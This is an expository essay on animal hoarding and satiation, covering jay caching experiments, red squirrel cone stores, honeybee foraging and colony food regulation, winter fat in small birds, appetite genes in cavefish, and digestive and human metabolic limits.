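A young red squirrel starts storing cones in its first autumn, before it has lived through a winter. Hand-raised California scrub-jays, a crow relative that hides nuts and insects, will hide stones if they have no suitable food. They also keep storing food when recovering it brings no reward, according to *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)*. In that study, the jays stored just as much food whether they could recover it after an hour or after two days. This suggests a drive to store that doesn't depend on expecting a particular benefit.

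The drive to store food depends partly on what the bird currently wants to eat. A jay that has eaten its fill of peanuts stores fewer of them. So a test of planning has to check whether the bird can store food for a need it doesn't feel yet. The *Bischof-Köhler hypothesis* is that only humans can act to meet such a need.

Caroline Raby and colleagues tested this in 2007 with eight scrub-jays. For six days, each bird spent its mornings in one of two compartments. In one it got breakfast, and in the other it got nothing for the first two hours. The food was powdered, so the birds couldn't store it. On the last evening the researchers unexpectedly gave them whole food and let them store it in both compartments. According to *Time in mind* (2026), the birds stored an average of 16.3 items in the compartment without breakfast and 5.4 in the other. In a second experiment, each compartment provided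 a different breakfast food, and the jays tended to store in each the food that it lacked.

The birds had only one chance to store food, so they couldn't have learned from an earlier success. But the psychologist Sara Shettleworth proposed a simpler explanation, that jays may tend to store a food where they haven't found it before. This habit would spread out their supplies and make them harder to raid, and a bird could follow it without thinking about the next morning.

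In *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays’ caching for the future*, Amodio, Brea and colleagues (2021) designed an experiment in which planning and this habit would lead a jay to store different foods. Each jay visited one of three compartments a day, in rotation, for nine days, while the food alternated daily between peanuts and macadamia nuts. A bird that started in compartment A with peanuts found peanuts there on days 1 and 7 and macadamias on day 4. If it followed the habit, it should store macadamias in A, because it had found them there less often. But its next visit to A would be on day 10, a macadamia day, so a bird that planned ahead should store peanuts there.

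The results supported neither explanation. One of the six jays stored food as a planner would, but two stored one item or none, and overall the birds showed no preference among compartments. Amodio and colleagues wondered whether the schedule was too hard to remember, so they tried a simpler version in which food was either present or absent. The results were much the same.

This is weak evidence against planning in scrub-jays, because Amodio and colleagues tested only a few birds, of a different species, on a harder schedule. But it does show that Shettleworth's explanation may not hold for all jays either. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* (2024) notes that Canada jays did not store food as the scrub-jays had in the breakfast experiment, and that some research on animal planning has failed to replicate. Raby's result is still striking, but it comes from only eight birds.

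Jays most likely have an unlearned drive to store food, and experience affects what they store and where. If Raby and colleagues are right, some jays also treat stored food as a means of avoiding hunger tomorrow, which would make them unusually similar to the agents Bostrom describes. On Shettleworth's account, storing food is useful but the bird doesn't have to know why. The red squirrels' hoarding gives little reason to prefer the explanation that requires foresight.

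### What ends hoarding

In Donald's estimates, the first 7,795 cones cut a squirrel's risk of dying over the winter by about 92 percentage points. Doubling the store could cut that risk by at most another 8 points. Extra cones may still help with breeding or the following winter, but each one probably adds less than the one before.

Squirrels with another source of food seem to store less. At the site with peanut butter, the average midden had 659 new cones, compared with 4,271 at the other site. The fed site was also more crowded, with 4.4 squirrels per hectare instead of 1.9, so there were fewer cones for each squirrel. Crowding alone doesn't explain the difference, because the fed squirrels also stored fewer new cones per hectare, about 2,900 compared with about 8,100. The trees there may have produced fewer cones, so this evidence is only suggestive.

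Spoilage reduces the value of a store. Amodio and colleagues recount that scrub-jays learned to stop storing a food that researchers always spoiled before the birds could recover it. The birds also keep track of what they have hidden. According to *Why might animals remember?*, they dig up fresh worms before peanuts, but choose the peanuts if the worms have been in the ground long enough to rot.

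Cold preserves food, so *Does caching strategy vary with microclimate in endangered Mt. Graham red squirrels?* predicted larger stores in colder parts of an Arizona mountain. But the University of Arizona's *Squirreling it away* reports that changes in hoarding there over 24 years were unrelated to average temperatures, and that squirrels put less into larders when few other squirrels were around. Rivals can steal stored cones, which makes each one less valuable, but they can also take cones that a squirrel hasn't collected yet. On this mountain, the need to collect cones before rivals do may matter more than the risk of theft.

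Gathering also takes time and exposes the animal to predators. Goshawks, lynx, owls and coyotes hunt red squirrels, and a squirrel can't guard its midden while it is away. If collecting another 1,000 cones would reduce a squirrel's risk of starving by one percentage point but add two points to its risk of being caught, it would do better to stop, even with cones still on the trees.

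## Honeybee workers that gather but do not breed

A red squirrel eats from its own larder or leaves it to one of its young, but other bees eat the nectar that a honeybee worker collects in July. Foragers usually survive only two or three weeks, so she will die long before winter, and she will normally leave no offspring.

### How selection acts on a worker without young

A worker's genes can still spread, because the young queens and males that her colony raises carry copies of many of them. In 1964 William Hamilton showed that natural selection favors helping relatives over breeding when the help adds more copies of a worker's genes to the next generation than her own young would have.

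A worker can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males, and a son carries half of her genes. A full sister carries three quarters of them, because a male bee has only one set of chromosomes and passes all of it to every daughter. A half-sister carries a quarter. Queens mate with many males, and if ten of them father equal numbers of daughters, the average sister carries 30% of a worker's genes. A worker that gives up one son therefore spreads more of her genes if her work lets the colony raise two more sisters as queens (2 × 0.3 = 0.6, against 0.5).

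A worker that does not lay eggs usually gives up much less than a son, because other workers eat most of the eggs that workers lay. The workers that eat the eggs also gain, because if the colony's workers have ten fathers, a son of the queen carries 25% of a worker's genes on average, while a son of another worker carries only 15%.

A colony reproduces by sending out males and by swarming, when the old queen leaves with many of the workers and one of her daughters takes over the nest. Both depend on stored food. Schmid-Hempel, Winston and Ydenberg (1993) argue in *Foraging of individual workers in relation to colony state* that a worker's behaviour should fit the state of her colony, because its members survive and reproduce together.

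### A year's supply of honey

Honeybees cluster together in winter instead of hibernating, and burn honey to keep part of the colony above 18°C even in severe frost. They also use honey to rear young in the coldest part of winter, so that many foragers are ready when the first flowers open. A colony that grows early can swarm early, which gives the new colony more time to build comb and fill it before the next winter.

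According to Bee Culture's *It's What's for Breakfast, Lunch and Dinner*, a colony needs 18 to 45 kg of honey on average for the winter and eats 14 to 54 kg of pollen a year. A fact sheet from 2imanagement says a colony eats 60 to 80 kg of honey over a whole year, which takes about twice that weight of nectar to make. These are rough figures. Rodney and Purdy, in *Dietary requirements of individual nectar foragers, and colony-level pollen and nectar consumption*, call the data on what colonies eat "sparse and primarily anecdotal".

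Honey is about 80% sugar, and a gram of sugar provides about 17 kJ. A colony that eats 60 to 80 kg of honey a year therefore uses 800 to 1,100 megajoules, an average of roughly 30 watts. If a forager brings home 20 microlitres of nectar per trip, 60 kg of honey takes about five million trips.

A colony has little time to gather its winter supply. Colonies in temperate climates may gain weight in only a few weeks of the year, according to Scientific Beekeeping. The Apiarist's *Weight for spring* describes how Thomas Seeley tracked the weight of unmanaged colonies for about 30 months in the early 1980s. His record shows how erratically nectar comes in. During a strong nectar flow, a large colony can make up to 3 kg of honey a day. At that rate it could gather a winter's supply in 6 to 15 days, ignoring what it eats in the meantime.

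### Why foragers come home with room to spare

Honeybee foragers have a lot to collect in little time, yet on average they carry much less nectar than their crops can hold. Rodney and Purdy report average loads of 6 to 33 microlitres under natural conditions, while a full crop holds about 55.

The marginal value theorem explains why a forager leaves a patch where food is getting harder to find. In *Honeybees maximize efficiency by not filling their crop*, Schmid-Hempel, Kacelnik and Houston (1985) tested bees where food did not get harder to find. They trained 12 marked workers to visit three artificial flowers 30 metres from the hive. Each flower held 1 microlitre of sugar solution, which they refilled after every visit. A sliding cover controlled how long a bee had to fly before she could land on the next flower. The average flight time ranged from about 4 seconds for one bee to 50 for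 another.

In their model, the reason to leave early is the weight of the nectar. Each extra milligram raises the energy a bee uses in flight by about 1%, and she carries the nectar from her first flower throughout the rest of the trip. How much this matters depends on the currency. Their example has 20 seconds of flight between flowers:

| | Leave after 19 flowers | Leave after 55 flowers (full crop) |
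|---|---|---|
| Energy collected | 191 J | 553 J |
| Energy used | 17 J | 57 J |
| Time, including unloading in the hive | 14 min | 34 min |
| Net gain per second | 0.20 J | 0.25 J |
| Net gain per joule used | 9.9 J | 8.7 J |

A bee that maximises her net rate of energy gain should fill her crop, because flying home and unloading take nearly five minutes however much she carries. If she instead maximises efficiency, the energy gained per unit of energy spent, she should leave after 19 flowers, before her load makes each further flight use too much energy.

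The real bees fitted the efficiency model better. Its predictions did not differ significantly from the loads of the 12 bees, while the rate model predicted nearly full crops in almost every condition and clearly failed to match them. Doubling or halving the bees' assumed energy use did not change which model fitted better. The efficiency model was less accurate when flights between flowers were long.

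To explain why a bee would save energy at the expense of time, Schmid-Hempel and colleagues pointed to evidence that a worker's flight muscles wear out after a certain amount of flying. Suppose she can use 5,700 joules in her life. If she fills her crop on each trip, she makes about 100 trips and brings home a net 50,000 joules in 56 hours. If she collects from only 19 flowers per trip, she makes about 330 trips and brings home a net 57,000 joules, but takes 79 hours. If a spider is likely to catch her after 56 hours, she should fill her crop, because the smaller loads would bring in only 40,000 joules by then.

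Ydenberg, Welham and colleagues (1994) generalized this argument in *Time and energy constraints and the relationships between currencies in foraging theory*. Suppose a forager delivers *b* joules per second and uses *c* joules per second doing it. If it can use only *E* joules a day on deliveries, it can work for *E* / *c* seconds and deliver *bE* / *c* joules, so it should forage in the most efficient way, the one with the highest *b* / *c*. If it runs out of time before energy, it should work at a higher rate, especially when it can quickly replace the energy it uses.

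### Challenges to the efficiency explanation

The model depends on the extra energy a bee uses to carry nectar. Without it, both currencies would favour a full crop in the example above. Moffatt, in *Changes in the metabolic rate of the foraging honeybee*, measured how much energy free-flying bees used at an automatic feeder. Each time the flow of sugar solution doubled, the bees used 18% more energy and left with loads 25% larger. But bees with the same weight in their crops also used more energy when the flow was faster, so the extra weight did not explain the increase. Moffatt concluded that the findings weaken the efficiency explanation, and suggested that bees return early to exchange information in the hive. Returning early may help a bee learn about better flowers sooner.

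*Honeybee economics* (Stabentheiner and Kovac, 2016) also did not find that a part-filled crop made bees more efficient. When sugar solution was unlimited, the bees spent extra energy warming themselves, which let them drink faster. When it flowed slowly, they saved energy where they could. This suggests that bees shift between favoring speed and favoring energy efficiency as conditions change. The study is weaker evidence about crop loads, because the bees drank from a single feeder and did not have to carry their loads from flower to flower.

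Energy alone may also be the wrong measure of foraging success. In *Paying for nectar with wingbeats*, Higginson and Gilbert (2004) seek to explain why foragers with worn wings accept lavender flower heads that bees with less wing wear reject. Experiments on bumblebees suggest that wing damage makes the wings beat faster without increasing the energy used in flight. If a bee's flight muscles can produce only a limited number of wingbeats, a bee with worn wings should spend less time searching. A model in which bees maximise energy gained per wingbeat predicted a decline in choosiness close to the one observed in the field.

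Houston, who worked on the 1985 study, later wrote with Charlton in *What Currency Do Bumble Bees Maximize?* (2010) that it is unclear why honeybees should maximise efficiency. They note that doing so may maximise the energy each bee brings home without maximising the rate at which the colony produces new workers. They also reanalysed four bumblebee studies that had seemed to support rate maximising, and efficiency fitted them just as well. On foxgloves, for example, the rate model predicted that a bee should leave after the fourth flower position and the efficiency model after the fifth, while the observed average was 4.55.

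It is well established that bees return with part-filled crops, but the reason is much less certain. In the 1985 experiment, efficiency predicted the size of their loads better than rate did. Under any of these explanations, a small load may help the colony gather more over the season, so we can't take it as a sign that the bees have enough.

### Pollen and honey

Colonies treat their two main foods differently. Nectar provides energy, and pollen provides the protein that young bees need to grow. In 1992 Jennifer Fewell and Mark Winston found that colonies with low stores of pollen brought in pollen 54% faster than colonies with high stores. About 80% of the difference came from individual foragers working harder and carrying larger loads, and the rest came from a larger share of foragers collecting pollen.

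Within 16 days, both groups had returned to the amount of pollen they had before the experiment. Fewell and Winston concluded that colonies regulate pollen around a *set point*, a level of reserves that an organism returns to whether it has too much or too little. The colonies with too much pollen gathered less until the surplus was gone, rather than using it to build a larger store.

In 1996 Fewell and Winston tested whether colonies with plenty of honey cut back on collecting nectar, as colonies with plenty of pollen had cut back on collecting pollen. They compared colonies with large and small stores of honey and found no such response.

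The difference makes sense if extra honey stays useful for longer than extra pollen. A colony uses pollen mainly to rear young, and bees store it in the cells around them, where a surplus takes up room that the queen could use for eggs. Honey keeps well, and the colony can't tell in July how long the winter will last. A colony that needs 45 kg may starve if it has only 30, but if it has 60 it can probably still use the surplus in spring.

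But honeybees do change their behavior when their colony's honey is removed. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Low food stores affect dance communication and health-related gene expression*, replaced the main honey comb in small observation hives with an empty one for six days, and gave other hives a full one. They later swapped the treatments. The bees without honey performed about 60% more waggle dances, which direct other foragers to food, although each dance attracted about 20% fewer followers. Wu and colleagues counted dances rather than measuring incoming nectar, so their result doesn't contradict the 1996 experiment. The empty comb also gave the bees more storage space, which may itself have encouraged dancing.

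Schulz, Huang and Robinson found in *Effects of colony food shortage on behavioral development in honey bees* that bees in colonies severely short of food began foraging at a younger age. Colonies may therefore have something like a minimum level of honey, below which they make a special effort to forage, but no upper level at which they stop. The upper limit may instead come from the nest, since bees can't store honey once the comb is full.

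### How a forager learns what the colony needs

Seeley showed in 1989 that a nectar forager, which doesn't inspect the stores, can judge the colony's situation by how hard it is to unload her nectar. When she returns, she looks for a food-storer, a somewhat younger worker that takes the nectar and puts it in a cell. She waits longer if many other foragers are arriving with nectar. She also waits longer if the comb is nearly full, because storers then take more time to find empty cells and come back for more.

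Small changes in arrival rates can greatly change the wait. In a simple model of a queue, if *f* loaded foragers and *s* free storers arrive each minute, the average wait is 1 / (*s* − *f*) minutes. With eight foragers and ten storers a minute, a forager waits 30 seconds on average. If the forager rate rises to 9.5 a minute, she waits two minutes.

The colony concentrates on its most profitable flowers when unloading nectar is slow, and also uses poorer ones when it is quick. A forager that waits a long time to unload may also perform a tremble dance, which recruits more bees to receive nectar. So a colony that finds a rich supply of nectar becomes both choosier about flowers and able to store more.

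Seeley described the delay as a cue, meaning that it carries information but did not evolve to do so. But selection has presumably shaped how foragers respond to it.

Pollen foragers seem to adjust how much they collect based partly on what other bees feed them. Camazine, Crailsheim and colleagues (1998), in *Protein trophallaxis and the regulation of pollen foraging by honey bees*, found that nurse bees, which eat pollen and feed the young, pass more protein to foragers when pollen stores rise. A well-fed forager could then collect less pollen without measuring the store.

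### Breeding colonies to hoard

If selection acts on workers through their relatives, a breeder should be able to change how much workers store by choosing which queens and males reproduce. Richard Hellmich and colleagues did this for pollen in the 1980s and separated high- and low-hoarding strains in a single generation. In *The effects of colony-level selection on the social organization of honey bee*, Page and Fondrk repeated the experiment with more colonies and looked at how the bees' behaviour changed.

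Researchers measured the pollen stored in 127 commercial colonies of similar size in Californian almond orchards. They chose ten colonies with a lot of pollen, which covered an average of 2,051 square centimetres of comb, and ten with little, which covered an average of 647. They raised queens and males from each group, controlled the matings by artificial insemination, and repeated the selection in each generation. The high strain stored 2.3 times as much pollen as the low strain after one generation, and six times as much by the third.

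The workers caused the difference in pollen storage between the two strains. When Page and Fondrk put third-generation queens into hives of ordinary workers, the strains at first stored similar amounts of pollen. The stores diverged only after the queens' daughters had grown up and replaced those workers.

High-strain colonies had 37% more bees collecting pollen and 16% fewer returning without it, but no more foragers overall, so selection had mostly moved foragers from one food to the other. Such a fast response shows that commercial colonies had plenty of heritable variation in hoarding, but it doesn't show that storing more pollen would help a wild colony. By the third generation, the high strain was raising significantly fewer young, because pollen had filled the space around them. When Page and Fondrk gave a later generation hives twice as large, the difference in young disappeared.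 But natural nests are closer in size to the smaller hives, so a wild colony that hoarded this much pollen would probably have fewer workers to send out with its next swarm.

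## Why animals stop eating: winter fat in small birds and the appetite of cavefish

Honeybee colonies regulate their pollen around a set point, and small birds also stop short of the largest reserves they could hold. A great tit goes to roost on a winter evening with less fat than it could carry, and a rufous hummingbird leaves thousands of flowers behind once it has fuelled for its journey.

An animal with a set point for fat eats more if researchers remove some of its fat and less if they fatten it. An animal at a physical limit can't eat more however much it needs, for example because its gut is already digesting as fast as it can. A third possibility is that the animal could eat more, but getting or carrying the extra food would do it more harm than good. Such an animal should stop earlier when that harm increases.

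These explanations can overlap. A bird may have a set point because selection favoured ancestors that stopped eating before their fat became dangerous, and the set point may move when the danger changes.

### Starvation against predation

A small bird lives on its fat overnight and replaces it the next day. If snow covers its food in the morning, the remaining fat determines how long it can survive. Lima (1986), in *Predation Risk and Unpredictable Feeding Conditions*, pointed out that a bird should be as fat as possible if starvation is the only danger, and as lean as possible if predators are the only danger. Fat increases the danger from predators because a heavier bird uses more energy and so has to spend more time feeding, often in the open. It is also likely to be worse at escaping a hawk.

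Suppose, using invented numbers, that each extra half gram of fat halves a bird's risk *s* of starving over the winter and adds three percentage points to the risk *p* that a hawk kills it. If the two risks are independent, the bird's total risk of dying is 1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *p*).

| Fat at dusk | Risk of starving | Risk from hawks | Total risk | Total risk if hawks are twice as dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
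| 0.5 g | 32% | 5% | 35.4% | 38.8% |
| 1.0 g | 16% | 8% | 22.7% | 29.4% |
| 1.5 g | 8% | 11% | 18.1% | 28.2% |
| 2.0 g | 4% | 14% | 17.4% | 30.9% |
| 2.5 g | 2% | 17% | 18.7% | 35.3% |
| 3.0 g | 1% | 20% | 20.8% | 40.6% |

The bird should carry 2 grams of fat. A third gram would make starvation very unlikely, but it would raise the risk of being killed by a hawk by more than it lowered the risk of starving. If hawks became twice as dangerous, the best reserve would fall to 1.5 grams, even though carrying half a gram less doubles the bird's risk of starving, from 4% to 8%. If a harsher winter instead doubled the risk of starving at every weight, the best reserve would rise to 2.5 grams.

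Lima simulated winters with unpredictable food shortages on a computer and found the same pattern. Birds should be fatter where shortages are more frequent or severe, and leaner where predators are more dangerous or the weather is warmer. This would explain why birds of the same species tend to be heavier farther north and in midwinter.

The simulation also predicted that birds should be fatter where food is more abundant, probably because they can put on fat with less time in the open. But more reliable food should make them leaner, because a bird that depends on a garden feeder that someone fills every morning has less need of a reserve.

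### Great tits as sparrowhawks vanished and returned

The sparrowhawk is the great tit's main predator in Britain. Its numbers collapsed around 1960, largely because of pesticides, and recovered after governments restricted the chemicals. Gosler, Greenwood and Perrins (1995), in *Predation risk and the cost of being fat*, compared these changes with the weights of British great tits since 1950. The tits became heavier while hawks were scarce and lighter again when the hawks returned. Warmer winters or more garden feeders don't easily explain this pattern, though they might explain a steady fall in weight.

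Gosler and colleagues concluded that individual tits had adjusted their mass, after ruling out that hawks had lowered the average weight by catching the fattest birds. The tits therefore seem to respond to danger within their own lives, without selection having to change the population.

Gosler notes in *Strategy and constraint in the winter fattening response to temperature* that great tits carry more fat when it is colder, and counts this as evidence that they trade one risk against the other. If small birds were lean only because they couldn't find enough food, they should be thinnest in the coldest weather, when they burn the most energy.

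Other birds show similar patterns. According to *Winter body mass and over-ocean flocking as components of danger management*, researchers have linked a decline in the midwinter fat of shorebirds and forest birds to the recovery of birds of prey since the ban on DDT in the 1970s. *Evidence of the Trade-Off between Starvation and Predation Risks in Ducks* extends the idea to ducks, which are much larger. The high-mountain snowfinches in *Beyond Circannual Fattening* (2026) were fattest in midwinter and lost much of the extra fat between February and March. Winter food is scarce and unpredictable in the mountains, and predators are probably less common than in the valleys, though the study did not measure predation.

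The evidence on how fat puts birds in danger is less consistent. Models of the trade-off usually assume that extra weight makes escape harder, which Walters (2017) considers plausible for small birds. Experiments by Witter and colleagues in 1994 and by Metcalfe and Ure in 1995 found that heavier birds took off more slowly and at a lower angle. But two 1998 studies, one by Kullberg and one by Veasey and colleagues, found that body mass had no substantial effect on flight.

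A bird may be able to compensate for extra fat by growing more flight muscle. It would then escape as fast as before, but the muscle would need energy too, so the bird would spend more time feeding where predators could find it. *Diurnal mass gain strategies and perceived predation risk in the great tit* (2005) tried to separate the dangers of poorer flight and longer exposure to predators by looking at when birds gain weight. A bird that puts on most of its fat late in the afternoon stays light for much of the day. The pattern of weight gain fitted the theory and suggested that poorer flight mattered more than longer exposure.

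Broggi and Nilsson (2023), in *Individual response in body mass and basal metabolism*, tested the trade-off more directly by exposing captive great tits to a week of increased starvation risk and a week of increased predation risk. They weighed each bird before and after. The birds' mass did not change under either treatment, but under starvation risk they lowered their *basal metabolic rate*, the rate at which a body uses energy at complete rest, saving fuel instead of storing more.

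A week in captivity may be too short to change a bird's reserves, and the experiment doesn't explain away the rise and fall in wild great tits' weights. But it suggests that fat is only one way a bird can prepare for a shortage. A chickadee also hides seeds, which add nothing to its weight.

### What turns hunger off

Lima's model is about the evolved function of a fat reserve. A bird can't know its chance of dying at each weight, so selection has to work through the mechanisms that make it hungry or full.

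Biologists understand these mechanisms best in mammals. As an animal eats, its stomach stretches and its gut releases hormones. These signals reach the brain through nerves and the blood and reduce hunger within minutes. They help end the meal, but they carry little information about how much fat the animal already has.

Fat tissue provides that information by releasing the hormone *leptin*. An animal with more fat usually has more leptin in its blood. In the hypothalamus, a part of the brain that helps control appetite, leptin makes certain neurons release another hormone, which activates the *melanocortin-4 receptor*, or MC4R. This receptor, which also responds to changes in insulin, suppresses appetite when it is active. When an animal loses fat, its leptin falls, the receptor becomes less active and the animal gets hungrier.

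This feedback can keep an animal's fat close to a set point, which depends partly on the receptor's sensitivity. If a mutation weakens the receptor, the same amount of leptin suppresses appetite less, so the animal keeps eating and gets fatter. Some people with mutations in the gene for MC4R have very large appetites and become obese.

### Cavefish that keep eating

Mexican tetras are small freshwater fish. Most live in rivers, but some populations colonised caves and lost their eyes and most of their colour. Plants can't grow in the dark, so the cavefish depend on food that seasonal floods or bats bring in. *Appetite-Controlling Endocrine Systems in Teleosts* describes them as opportunistic feeders that eat large amounts whenever food appears and do not sleep.

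In *Melanocortin 4 receptor mutations contribute to the adaptation of cavefish* (2015), Aspiras, Rohner and colleagues bred river and cave fish in the laboratory and compared how they ate, stored fat and coped with fasting. During two months without food, fish from three caves lost half as much weight as river fish. When fed regularly, fish from the Tinaja cave had about five times as much fat, relative to protein, as river fish.

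When both could eat freely, Tinaja fish also ate 2.4 times as much in a day as river fish. A well-fed Tinaja fish ate about as much as a river fish that had gone without food for a month, and a month's fast did not make Tinaja fish eat more. So their appetite seemed to depend very little on whether they had eaten recently. Each of these groups had only six fish, but the difference between well-fed Tinaja and river fish was large.

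Aspiras and colleagues then looked for a cause in the genes that act on the leptin pathway. Tinaja fish had three changes in MC4R, including one at a position where mutations are associated with obesity in people. In cultured cells, the Tinaja version of the receptor was less active at rest and responded more weakly to stimulation.

Tinaja and river fish differ in many other genes, so comparing them can't show how the receptor affects a living fish. The population in another cave, Pachón, has both versions of the receptor gene, which allowed a better test. Young Pachón fish with two copies of the weaker version ate about 20% more over a week than relatives with one copy, and lost less weight during a later three-week fast.

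The variant is only part of the explanation, and other genes must contribute. It had no detectable effect on the appetite of older Pachón fish, and even in young ones its effect was much smaller than the difference between Tinaja and Pachón fish.

The variant probably reached the caves with the river fish that colonised them. Among 114 wild river fish, six had one copy and one had two, so the variant made up 3.5% of all copies of the gene. All 42 fish that Aspiras and colleagues tested from eight caves other than Pachón had two copies of a weakened version, although three of those caves supplied only one fish each. River fish still bring the ordinary version into the caves, so selection has probably kept removing it. A neighbouring gene could have been the target of selection, but the weakened receptor makes MC4R a strong candidate.

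Pachón cavefish had more than twice as much fat as river fish without eating detectably more. *Enhanced lipogenesis through Pparγ helps cavefish adapt to food scarcity* found that cavefish livers have more of a protein that promotes fat production, and that blocking it made the fish store less fat. Riddle, Aspiras and colleagues (2018), in *Insulin resistance in cavefish as an adaptation to a nutrient-limited environment*, argue that even insulin resistance, which contributes to diabetes in people, helps cavefish live with scarce food. Tinaja cavefish developed large, fatty livers, but preliminary studies found no obvious effect on their health or life span.

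The cavefish show that selection can change satiation. A cavefish that stopped eating as soon as a river fish does might starve before the next flood. Lima's trade-off also favours large reserves in a cave, where food shortages are long and there are probably few predators. In a river, the same appetite would probably do more harm than good.

Researchers feed laboratory cavefish three times a day, so the fish don't need to prepare for a shortage, but the Tinaja fish still overeat. Their appetite suits the conditions in which their ancestors evolved, and it persists when the extra fat no longer has a use. This fits an explanation based on selection better than one in which each fish eats more to serve its present goals.

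### Limits on digestion

Even a very hungry animal can digest only so much. Jeschke (2007), in *When carnivores are “full and lazy”*, modelled when digestion, and not the supply of prey, determines how much a predator eats. Suppose a predator searches effectively at rate *a*, needs time *b* to catch and eat each item, and needs time *c* to digest it. At prey density *x*, it spends an average of 1 / (*ax*) looking for each item. If digestion takes longer than catching and eating, the predator starts to fill up when

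1 / (*ax*) + *b* = *c*

or at a density of

*x* = 1 / (*a*(*c* − *b*))

Red knots are wading birds that swallow mussels whole. By Jeschke's figures, a knot effectively searches 0.16 square metres a minute, and takes 0.01 minutes to handle a mussel and 0.5 minutes to digest it. Digestion limits how much it eats once mussel density exceeds 1 / (0.16 × 0.49), or about 13 per square metre. Measured densities range from 10 to 5,000, so knots should often have more food than they can digest. At 100 mussels per square metre, finding and eating one takes only 0.07 minutes, so the bird could digest continuously by feeding for about 15% of the time.

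A larger gut would let the bird eat more, but it would also use more energy and be hard to fill when food was scarce. Selection may therefore favour a gut that suits lean periods but is too small for rich ones. Animals can partly adjust the size of their gut. A red knot can grow its gizzard, the muscular stomach that crushes shells, from 4 to 8 grams in roughly one to three weeks. Gut size can therefore physically limit how much a bird eats on a given day and still reflect a balance of benefits and drawbacks over a longer period.

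Jeschke also compared the kill rates of 16 species of birds and mammals with estimates of how much energy they needed. On average, they met their needs in 88% of cases, and in 61% they killed at least 10% more than they needed. Wolves fell short in only one of 38 cases, while Arctic skuas, seabirds that often steal fish from other birds, fell short in both of their cases.

These figures don't show that the predators were full. A wolf may meet its daily needs and still be able to eat more, and scavengers may eat part of what it kills. The average also weights every species equally, even one with data from only two cases.

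Coblentz, Novak and DeLong (2023), in *Predator feeding rates may often be unsaturated under typical prey densities*, measured something closer to fullness. They took 2,152 estimates of how predators' feeding rates change with prey density, mostly from laboratory experiments, and estimated natural prey densities from the prey's body mass. Their index was

*I* = *ahR* / (1 + *ahR*)

where *a* is the rate at which the predator searches an area or volume, *h* is the time it needs to process each item and *R* is the density of prey. The result is also the predator's feeding rate as a fraction of its maximum. A predator with an index of 0.06 is eating at 6% of the fastest rate it could reach.

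Coblentz and colleagues found that half of their saturation estimates were below 0.06 at typical prey densities. At unusually high densities (the 90th percentile), the median was 0.57. They concluded that predators may often be far from saturated except when prey are unusually abundant.

They think their method is more likely to overestimate saturation than underestimate it, because predators usually find prey more easily in a simple laboratory tank than in the wild. But they looked at one kind of prey at a time, and a predator that eats several kinds may fill up sooner. A short experiment with a hungry predator can also miss the effect of digestion, so Jeschke used only long-term experiments to estimate digestion times from feeding rates.

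The two studies are easier to reconcile if we distinguish meeting energy needs from eating at the maximum rate. *Simple, Universal Rules Predict Trophic Interaction Strengths* proposes that predators should meet their energy needs even when prey are fairly scarce, and should reach their maximum feeding rate only near the highest prey densities they are likely to encounter. Spare capacity lets them eat more when prey are abundant, but a gut much larger than that would seldom be worth the energy needed to maintain it. Most of the predators in Jeschke's comparison could therefore have met their needs without being full. His claim that carnivores are often "full and lazy" probably holds best when prey are abundant.

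### A ceiling on energy use

Digestion may also limit how much energy people can use over long periods. In *Extreme events reveal an alimentary limit on sustained maximal human energy expenditure*, Thurber, Dugas and colleagues (2019) expressed energy use as a multiple of basal metabolic rate to compare people of different sizes. They combined data from triathlons, the Tour de France, arctic treks and pregnancy with new measurements of runners crossing the United States. The runners covered about a marathon a day, six days a week, for 14 to 20 weeks.

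The highest multiple that people sustained fell as events got longer. For events lasting more than half a day, it was about

8.78 − 2.73 log₁₀ *d*

where *d* is the number of days. This gives a limit of about 5 for the 23 days of the Tour de France and 2.9 for a 140-day run. The curve reaches 2.5 after about 200 days, and Thurber and colleagues proposed that people can't exceed roughly this level indefinitely. But a logarithmic curve never levels off. This one would reach zero after about four and a half years, so it can't establish a lasting ceiling without other evidence.

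The better evidence comes from how much energy people absorb, which Thurber and colleagues estimated by adjusting energy use for changes in weight. Intake averaged 2.36 times the basal rate across studies of endurance events and of volunteers who overate while doing very little. This suggests that the gut, or other organs that process food, sets the limit. Someone with a basal rate of 1,600 kilocalories a day could absorb about 4,000. If they used 8,000, the other 4,000 would have to come from their own body, and they would lose about half a kilogram a day.

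The runners seemed to save energy as the race went on. For the three whose resting metabolism the researchers measured, energy use fell from 3.76 times the resting rate in the first week to 2.81 in the last. They were using about 600 kilocalories a day less than expected from their weight and mileage. But *Energy balance in cyclists on plant‐based diets during a 30‐day, 4300‐km ride* followed two people across Canada, and the woman's energy use rose by more than 500 kilocalories a day during the ride.

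Best, Sadhir and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra-endurance athletes and the metabolic ceiling*, tested the proposed limit on 14 athletes who seemed likely to exceed it. They measured energy use with doubly labelled water, which contains heavier forms of hydrogen and oxygen. Researchers use the rate at which these leave the body to calculate how much carbon dioxide a person produces, and so how much energy they use. The highest measurement was just over seven times the basal rate, according to Science News' *Even for elite athletes, the body’s metabolism has its limits*. But the athletes averaged 2.43 times the basal rate over their hardest 30 weeks, and 2.39 times over 52 weeks.

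Four athletes exceeded 2.5 over these longer periods, the highest reaching 2.74, so the ceiling seems to be approximate. Best and colleagues also estimated the long-term figures from training records, after measuring energy use over shorter periods. Smithsonian Magazine's *How Far Is Too Far for Ultra-Endurance Athletes* reports that the athletes moved less outside training as they neared the limit, for example by fidgeting less. Equations based only on training could miss some of the energy this saved.

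The triathlete Kristian Blummenfelt may be a more serious exception. In *Training volume and total energy expenditure*, Dasa, Bu and colleagues (2024) measured his energy use at 7,019 to 8,506 kilocalories a day. He trained about as much for 53% of a three-year period as he did then, so they argued that he probably exceeded the ceiling for most of that time. Even the lower figure would be within the ceiling only if his basal rate were about 2,800 kilocalories a day, which is implausibly high.

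But Blummenfelt's reported food intake was 4,899 to 6,360 kilocalories a day, roughly 2,000 below his energy use at either end of the range. At the usual conversion of about 7,650 kilocalories per kilogram, he would lose more than 90 kilograms in a year. Either he ate much more than he reported, or he didn't use energy at that rate for most of the year. Measuring his intake and energy use together over many months would help show which is true.

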